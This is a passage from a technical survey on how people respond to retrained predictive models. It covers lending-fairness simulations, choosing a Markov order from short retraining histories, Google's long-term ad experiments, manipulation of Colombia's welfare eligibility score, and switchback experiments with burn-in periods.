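Robust retraining also gives the graph a longer memory, because the bounds use records from earlier rounds. In the simulation, the program stored up to 500,000 past observations. If it dropped the oldest first, the stored observations covered at least five rounds, since the bank could accept at most 100,000 applicants per round.

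### The simulations compared

The table shows how the choice of horizon affects each simulation's conclusion.

| Simulation | Assumed response | Length | When the main effect appeared | Would a shorter horizon change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues: credit scoring | Applicants change three features at once | Until the models settle, if they do | Within a few rounds for small ε | Yes, if it ends before convergence or divergence is visible |
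| Brown and colleagues: credit scoring | Three groups react with lags of 0, 1 and 2 rounds | 300 rounds | Group gap in the first ten rounds | Not for the early gap, but possibly for convergence |
| Liu and colleagues: lending | Scores change after repayment or default | 1 round | In that round | It cannot be shorter, but a longer one could reverse the verdict |
| *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*: lending | Applicants' features change under the lending policy | 200 rounds | Large group gap in the first 20 rounds, small gap later | Yes, a 20-round run would miss the later convergence |
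| Veprikov and colleagues: regression | Users' outcomes follow predictions, with noise | At most 1,400 steps with a window, unlimited with sampled updates | Change near step 600 with a window | Yes, if the modeller extrapolates from the first 600 steps |
| Valdrighi and colleagues: lending | Scores change with the predicted chance of repayment | 400 rounds | Bounds tightened quickly, then slowly | It would overstate the final distance of robust retraining |

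### The response is an assumption

Changing how people respond to the model can matter as much as changing the horizon. *Equal Improvability* (2022) compares fairness rules in a simulation where rejected applicants try to improve. In the original version, an applicant at distance d below the cutoff improves by 1/(d + β)², where β is a small constant. A second version uses the logarithm of this amount, or zero if the logarithm is negative. With β = 0.2, an applicant 0.3 below the cutoff improves by 4 in the first version and 1.39 in the second, while an applicant 1 below improves by 0.69 in the first and not at all in the second. In one example using the second version, the paper's proposed rule reduced long-term unfairness, while three other rules increased it.

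Two simulations of lending make incompatible assumptions about rejected applicants. Liu and colleagues assume that rejection leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, the score depends on the predicted probability of repayment, not on whether the bank grants the loan. At their lowest response strength, 50, an applicant with a 30% chance of repaying and a predicted 40% chance loses 50 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4 points, even though the bank rejects the application. They chose this smooth response partly because a sharp cutoff can violate the sensitivity condition of the convergence theorem.

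*FairSense* (2025) describes its simulations as a "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on the model of the environment. It takes its assumptions about lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing from earlier studies. It checks its results against earlier analyses where they exist, but reports no known earlier work on long-term fairness for opioid risk scores. Agreement between simulations is weaker evidence when they share data or assumptions, as the two credit-scoring simulations do.

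The researcher chooses both the response and its lag. Brown and colleagues assumed lags of zero, one and two rounds, and they acknowledge that there is no clear way in practice to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure how sensitive it is. Their simulation shows the effects of those lags but provides no evidence that real borrowers have them. A modeller without data on the lag can run the simulation with several plausible values and check whether the conclusion changes.

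## What records of deployed systems reveal about lag and order

An organisation that logs its deployments can try to estimate the Markov order instead of assuming it. The main obstacle is that most retraining histories are short. Field studies and experiments measure people's reactions more directly, but usually to a single change rather than a series of retrained models.

### Comparing orders on the same records

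Statisticians choose a Markov order by fitting models of several orders to the same sequence of states. The likelihood, L, is the probability that a fitted model assigns to the recorded sequence. A higher order never has a lower maximum likelihood, because it includes every lower order as a special case. The usual methods correct for this advantage in different ways:

- **Likelihood-ratio test:** The analyst doubles the difference in ln L between the two orders. If the lower order is correct and the sequence is long, the result follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. A value in the top 5% of that distribution counts against the lower order.
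- **Bayesian information criterion (BIC):** The analyst calculates −2 ln L + p ln n for each order, where p is the number of free parameters and n the number of transitions, and picks the order with the smallest result.
- **Bayesian order selection:** The analyst averages the likelihood over all parameter values, weighted by a prior distribution, instead of taking its maximum. Extra parameters lower this average unless they improve the fit enough.

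*A Bayesian model for estimation and order selection in high order Markov chains* (Heiner, Kottas and Munch, 2018) gives a repeating sequence in which the second lag matters: 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, and so on. A first-order model gives each state about a one-half chance of coming next, whereas a second-order model predicts every step correctly. Suppose state 1 is an engaged audience, state 2 is a bored one, and the video platform has records of 24 rounds. We fit both models to the last 22 rounds, each of which has two predecessors.

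| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 2 | 4 |
| −2 ln L | 30.3 | 0 |
| BIC | 36.5 | 12.4 |
| Average likelihood under uniform priors | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

All three methods select order two. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 30.3, above the 5% threshold of 6.0. If both orders were equally probable beforehand, the odds now favour order two by about 17,000 to 1.

### Two years of monthly retraining

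That sequence is an easy case because it has only two states and no randomness. With S states per slice, order k has S^k possible histories. Each needs its own S − 1 free probabilities, so the total is

S^k × (S − 1).

A Markov chain with four states has 12 free parameters at order one, 48 at order two and 192 at order three. An organisation that has retrained monthly for two years has 24 models and only 23 transitions between them.

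A second-order model cannot have a lower BIC than a first-order model on these records, however strong the second lag is. Its 36 extra parameters add 36 × ln 22 = 111 to its BIC. Even a perfect fit can lower −2 ln L by at most 2 × 22 × ln 4 = 61 relative to the first-order model, because a first-order model always fits at least as well as giving each state a probability of 1/4. The organisation would need at least 54 monthly models, or four and a half years of records, before the second-order model could have the lower BIC.

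A likelihood-ratio statistic could exceed its 5% threshold of 51, but the result would be unreliable. There are 16 possible pairs of states and only 22 transitions, so many pairs occur once or never. When a pair occurs once, a second-order model perfectly fits the state that followed, even if that state followed by chance.

A higher-order model also needs more information about how the process starts. *Learning dynamic Bayesian networks with mixed variables* (Bøttcher, 2005) defines a network of order k by a repeating template of k + 1 slices and a separate network for each of the first k slices, which have fewer than k predecessors. A single retraining history contains each of those first slices only once. Heiner and colleagues avoid estimating their probabilities by treating the first observations as given.

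A mixed-memory model needs fewer parameters than a full Markov chain of the same order. In Raftery's version, the mixture transition distribution, all lags share one transition table, and each extra lag adds only a weight. With four states and three lags, it has 14 parameters, while the full chain has 192. Heiner and colleagues extend this model so that lags can interact. For the same states and lags, their version has 65 parameters if at most two lags interact.

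To find the order, they include more lags than they expect to need and can use a prior that favours putting nearly all the weight on a few of them. This also helps when the important lags are not consecutive. In one of their simulations, the next state depends directly on the states one, three and four steps back, but not two. An analyst who added one lag at a time and stopped at the first that brought no improvement could miss lags three and four. Their simulations used up to 1,000 training observations, far more than the number of retraining rounds most organisations have.

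If the records are numbers and the effects are linear, each extra lag adds only one coefficient. When half the platform's audience reacts one round late, the last two models each have a coefficient of 0.3. If retraining has settled, apart from random variation, the standard error of the second coefficient is about 0.2 with 22 transitions, so the platform could easily mistake a real lag for noise. It would need about 80 transitions for an 80% chance of detecting the lag at the 5% level.

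### What individual records add

Records of individuals provide many more transitions. If 1,000 people each have 24 rounds of records, a second-order model has 22,000 transitions to fit. With four states, the second-order model has a lower BIC than a first-order model if it reduces −2 ln L by more than 0.016 per transition. With only 22 transitions, the required reduction is 5.1 per transition, which exceeds the largest possible reduction of 2.8. This calculation assumes that people behave independently and follow the same transition probabilities.

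Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test of the order that doesn't require a particular formula for these probabilities. It is valid when either the number of people or the number of time points is large. The procedure is:

1. Train a model to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Train another model to predict the previous state from the current state and action.
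3. Check whether the errors of the two models are correlated. In a first-order process they are not, because the current state and action contain everything that connects the past to the future.
4. If the errors are correlated, add another past time point to the state and repeat the test. Stop when the test no longer rejects.

The test can detect nonlinear dependence because the analyst applies it to many random functions of the states. It also tolerates some error in the machine learning models, because the expected product of the errors in step 3 is zero if either model is correct.

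Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state consisted of blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The p-values for orders one to four were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at their 1% significance level they chose order four, or four hours of history. At a 10% level, they would have rejected order four and tested higher orders.

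They then learned treatment policies from three of the patients and evaluated them on the other three, repeating this for every possible split. The policy with four hours of history had the highest estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour and −54.9 for eight. This is good evidence that one hour is too short, but weak evidence that four hours is better than eight.

### What individual records cannot show

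The test assumes that a fixed policy chooses the actions, whereas retraining changes the policy every round. An organisation can apply the test to the period between two retrainings to learn how much of a person's history matters under the current model. The result does not show how people react when a new model replaces the current one.

Observing more people does not solve this problem if everyone gets the same model. A million borrowers observed over 24 rounds have reacted to only 24 models. Suppose individual outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 1, and events that affect everyone, such as holidays, shift each round's mean with a standard deviation of 0.04. The mean outcome of 100 people then has a standard deviation of 0.108, which falls to 0.041 with 10,000 people and 0.040 with a million. Beyond about 10,000 people, adding more barely improves the estimated response to the model,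 and a more precise estimate requires more rounds.

The people in the records may also react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a routing app that tests a model in San Francisco before releasing it throughout the Bay Area. In the theory's worst case, the test group's behaviour confirms the predictions while the wider population's behaviour contradicts them. This could happen if a recommended road stays clear when a few test users take it but becomes congested when everyone does.

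Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their results with more than 60 million rows of German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. They calculate how a bound on the difference between a model's performance in the sample and in the population grows as job centres assign more people to job training. The bound concerns how far findings from a sample generalise, so even this large dataset does not provide a measured response lag for model retraining.

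### When a missing variable looks like a long memory

Unrecorded variables, such as group membership in the model by Creager and colleagues, can also make a test of the Markov order give the wrong result. Shi and colleagues show this with a standard puzzle in which a tiger stays behind one of two doors and a listener hears it behind the correct door 70% of the time.

Suppose the latest sound came from the left. If the previous sound came from the right, the two cancel out, and the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.5. If the previous sound also came from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.84, and the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.64. The earlier sound improves the prediction although it has no effect on the next sound. Every older sound also adds some information, so no finite number of lags is enough.

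In simulations with 50 to 200 sequences of 20 time points, the test rejected Markov orders from one to ten well over half the time in almost all cases, at a 10% significance level. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's position to the state, the rejection rate fell to about the level expected by chance, so the absence of that one variable had made every order look too low.

If the test keeps rejecting as the analyst adds lags, a hidden state is a plausible explanation. A real delay of three rounds should stop causing rejections once the state includes those rounds. But the test detected the hidden tiger less often at higher orders, so with short records it may stop rejecting because it has become too weak. A modeller should therefore check for missing variables, such as marketing campaigns or changes in eligibility rules, before adding more arrows from earlier rounds.

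### When the time step is too coarse

The interval between records can also change the apparent order, even when the audience's behavior stays the same. Take again the repeating sequence 1, 1, 2, 2, which has order two. If the platform records every second round, it gets 1, 2, 1, 2, which a first-order model predicts perfectly. If it records every fourth round, it gets 1, 1, 1, 1, so the audience seems never to change and the apparent order is zero.

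Sparse records can also make feedback look weaker than it is. If the distance to the stable point shrinks to 60% of its previous value each week, it shrinks to about 13% (0.6⁴) over four weeks. A modeller with only four-weekly records might conclude that the past hardly matters, even though each week has a considerable effect on the next.

Averaging has the opposite effect on the order. Suppose a first-order process has a correlation of 0.6 between successive weeks, and the organisation stores only two-week averages. Successive averages have a correlation of 0.48. If the averages also followed a first-order process, averages two periods apart would have a correlation of 0.48² = 0.23, but it is actually 0.17. A regression on the last two averages therefore gives the older one a coefficient of −0.07, which is caused by the averaging and not by a delayed reaction.

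Coarse records can also hide the direction of cause and effect. If drivers react to a forecast on Tuesday and engineers retrain the model on Wednesday, a weekly slice contains both events, which brings back the cycle that indexing the variables by time removed. Daily timestamps avoid this problem, and the modeller can still combine days later.

### How Google users adjusted to ads

Google measured a lag directly by studying how the ads people saw changed their willingness to click on later ones. An ordinary A/B test, which compares a new system B with the current system A, mixes this learned behaviour with B's immediate effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that running the test for longer is not enough to separate the two, because the immediate effect also changes with the season and with other updates, and even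 small changes in it can be larger than the learned effect.

They used two designs to separate the effects. Both identify users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser.

- **Post-period:** After several months, both groups get the same system. Any remaining difference between them must come from what they experienced before. The disadvantage is that no result is available until the treatment ends.
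- **Cookie-day experiment:** One group gets system B throughout. Every day, a second group is drawn at random from users who normally get system A, and it gets B for that day only. Comparing the groups shows the learned effect while it develops.

The cookie-day design tests the Markov order by experiment. Both groups use the same system today, so if their responses differ, today's system alone does not determine the response. A graph that contains only the deployed systems then needs an order above one, unless each time slice also includes a variable for users' habits.

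Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' average willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten. A long-term study usually lasted about three months. Geometric decay with a constant update share has the same shape, so these curves give some empirical support for assuming a constant share.

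To see what a short test would miss, suppose a new system shows 10% more ads, which eventually makes users 15% less willing to click on each one. Suppose also that half of the remaining decline happens every 30 days.

| Time since the change | Clicks per ad | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No change | +10% |
| 7 days | −2% | +8% |
| 90 days | −13% | −4% |
| Eventually | −15% | −6.5% |

A one-week test would favour the new system, even though the system reduces clicks in the long run. In this example, the update share is 0.5 for 30-day rounds and about 0.15 for weekly rounds. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that Google's findings led it to halve the ad load on its mobile search pages.

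The experiments are limited evidence about retraining. They measured averages over many users, so the curves don't distinguish gradual adjustment by every user from complete adjustment by a few users each day. Randomising cookies also cannot reveal how advertisers react, and advertisers may have a different lag. If a system drives some users away, an average over those who remain can miss part of its effect. Each study measured the reaction to one lasting change, whereas a retraining loop may replace the model before users have finished adjusting to it.

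### How officials learned to manipulate a welfare score

Reactions can also start years after deployment. From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households and calculated a poverty score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for poorer families. In urban areas, people with scores of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover examined about 18 million individual records from this system in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010).

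They looked for an excess of scores just below the cutoff. Real living conditions should produce a smooth distribution, and separate household surveys, in which nobody gained from a low score, did show a smooth distribution. The timing of the excess was informative because the government gave municipal officials the exact formula some time after July 1997.

| Study ends in | What the records show |
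|---|---|
| 1996 | No clear excess below the cutoff |
| 1997 | Many extra interviews before the elections, but still no clear excess |
| 1998 | A sharp drop in the number of scores just above 47 |
| 2003 | A larger drop, after five years of growth |

The extra interviews before elections were an earlier reaction. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, so local politicians could gain support by arranging more of them. Once people knew they needed a low score, and once officials had the formula, changing the answers became more useful than adding interviews.

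Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, and 91% had been interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded about 45,000 interviews in a single day, all with a score of 31. Most of the manipulated scores matched the recorded answers, so someone had usually changed the answers and not just the final score.

A study of only the first year would have found no manipulation at the cutoff. Even the first three years of records would not have shown how the system would respond later, because releasing the formula changed what officials could do. A modeller could represent this with a variable for officials' knowledge of the formula. A fixed four-year lag would fit the same dates but would wrongly predict a four-year delay if the next formula were public from the start.

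The records cannot show how quickly each household or official reacted, because most households had only one interview. The excess was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, so the national curve combines places that reacted differently. The government used the same scoring system throughout, so the study shows how people reacted over ten years to one rule that was never retrained.

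### Switching a system on and off

Randomising individuals does not work well when people affect each other. If half of all drivers get a new traffic forecast, they change the traffic for the other half. A switchback experiment avoids this by switching everyone between two versions of the system at the same time. The difficulty is carryover, where the previous version still affects behaviour after a switch.

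Analysts can deal with carryover by assuming it ends after a fixed number of periods. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, derive efficient switching times under this assumption and propose a way to test the assumed length. This number plays the same role as the Markov order in a graph that contains only the deployed versions.

Another approach is to discard a burn-in, the first few periods after each possible switch. This reduces bias but leaves fewer observations. For example, suppose a quarter of the population adjusts to the current version in each period. An experiment has 20 blocks of ten periods, and the analyst chooses the version for each block at random. In the jth period of a block, the expected difference between the versions is (1 − 0.75^j) times the long-run effect.

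Let the full effect be 1, and let each period have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we count only this noise towards the standard error, the results are:

| Periods discarded per block | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 4 | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Discarding four periods gives the smallest total error, even though about a third of the response has yet to appear when the analyst starts counting. Longer blocks also reduce carryover, but they leave fewer switches to average out slow changes such as seasons.

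In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) analyse this trade-off for systems in which the influence of the past decays geometrically. Without a burn-in, the error falls in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error requires an experiment eight times as long. With a well-chosen burn-in, the rate is close to T^(−1/2), and the experiment needs to be only a little more than four times as long.

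Checking whether the burn-in is long enough is harder than using it. An analyst could compare the estimates after discarding four and eight periods. A large difference would show that four were too few. In the example, the expected difference is 0.06, but its standard error is 0.26, so the experiment would have to be about 65 times as long for the difference to reach two standard errors. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that the carryover has ended.

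Retraining during the experiment creates another kind of carryover. If developers train both versions on the same pool of records, each version learns from behaviour the other caused. A burn-in removes the periods when people are still adjusting but leaves old records in the pool. Developers would need to keep separate training data for each version.

### Measuring the response in every round

None of these field studies measured the response to each new model over many retrainings of the same system. They give evidence about how quickly people react, but they don't show whether the feedback coefficient and the lag stay the same from one retraining to the next.

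An organisation could measure how users respond to a new model by keeping a random group on the previous model in every round. Both models would be in use at the same time, so events that affect everyone would cancel out of the comparison, and a large number of users would make the estimate precise. Keeping some groups on old models for longer would also show how the response builds up.

Suppose the platform in the running example has 100,000 users in each group, and individual outcomes again have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the groups' mean outcomes then has a standard error of 0.0045. When θ(3) replaces θ(2), the expected difference is 0.6 × 0.144 = 0.086, which is easy to detect. When θ(10) replaces θ(9), the expected difference is only 0.0024, because the two models are almost identical. To keep measuring the response after retraining has settled, the platform would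 have to vary its predictions deliberately.

Like any experiment that randomises individuals, this design works only if the groups have little effect on each other, which rules out traffic forecasts.
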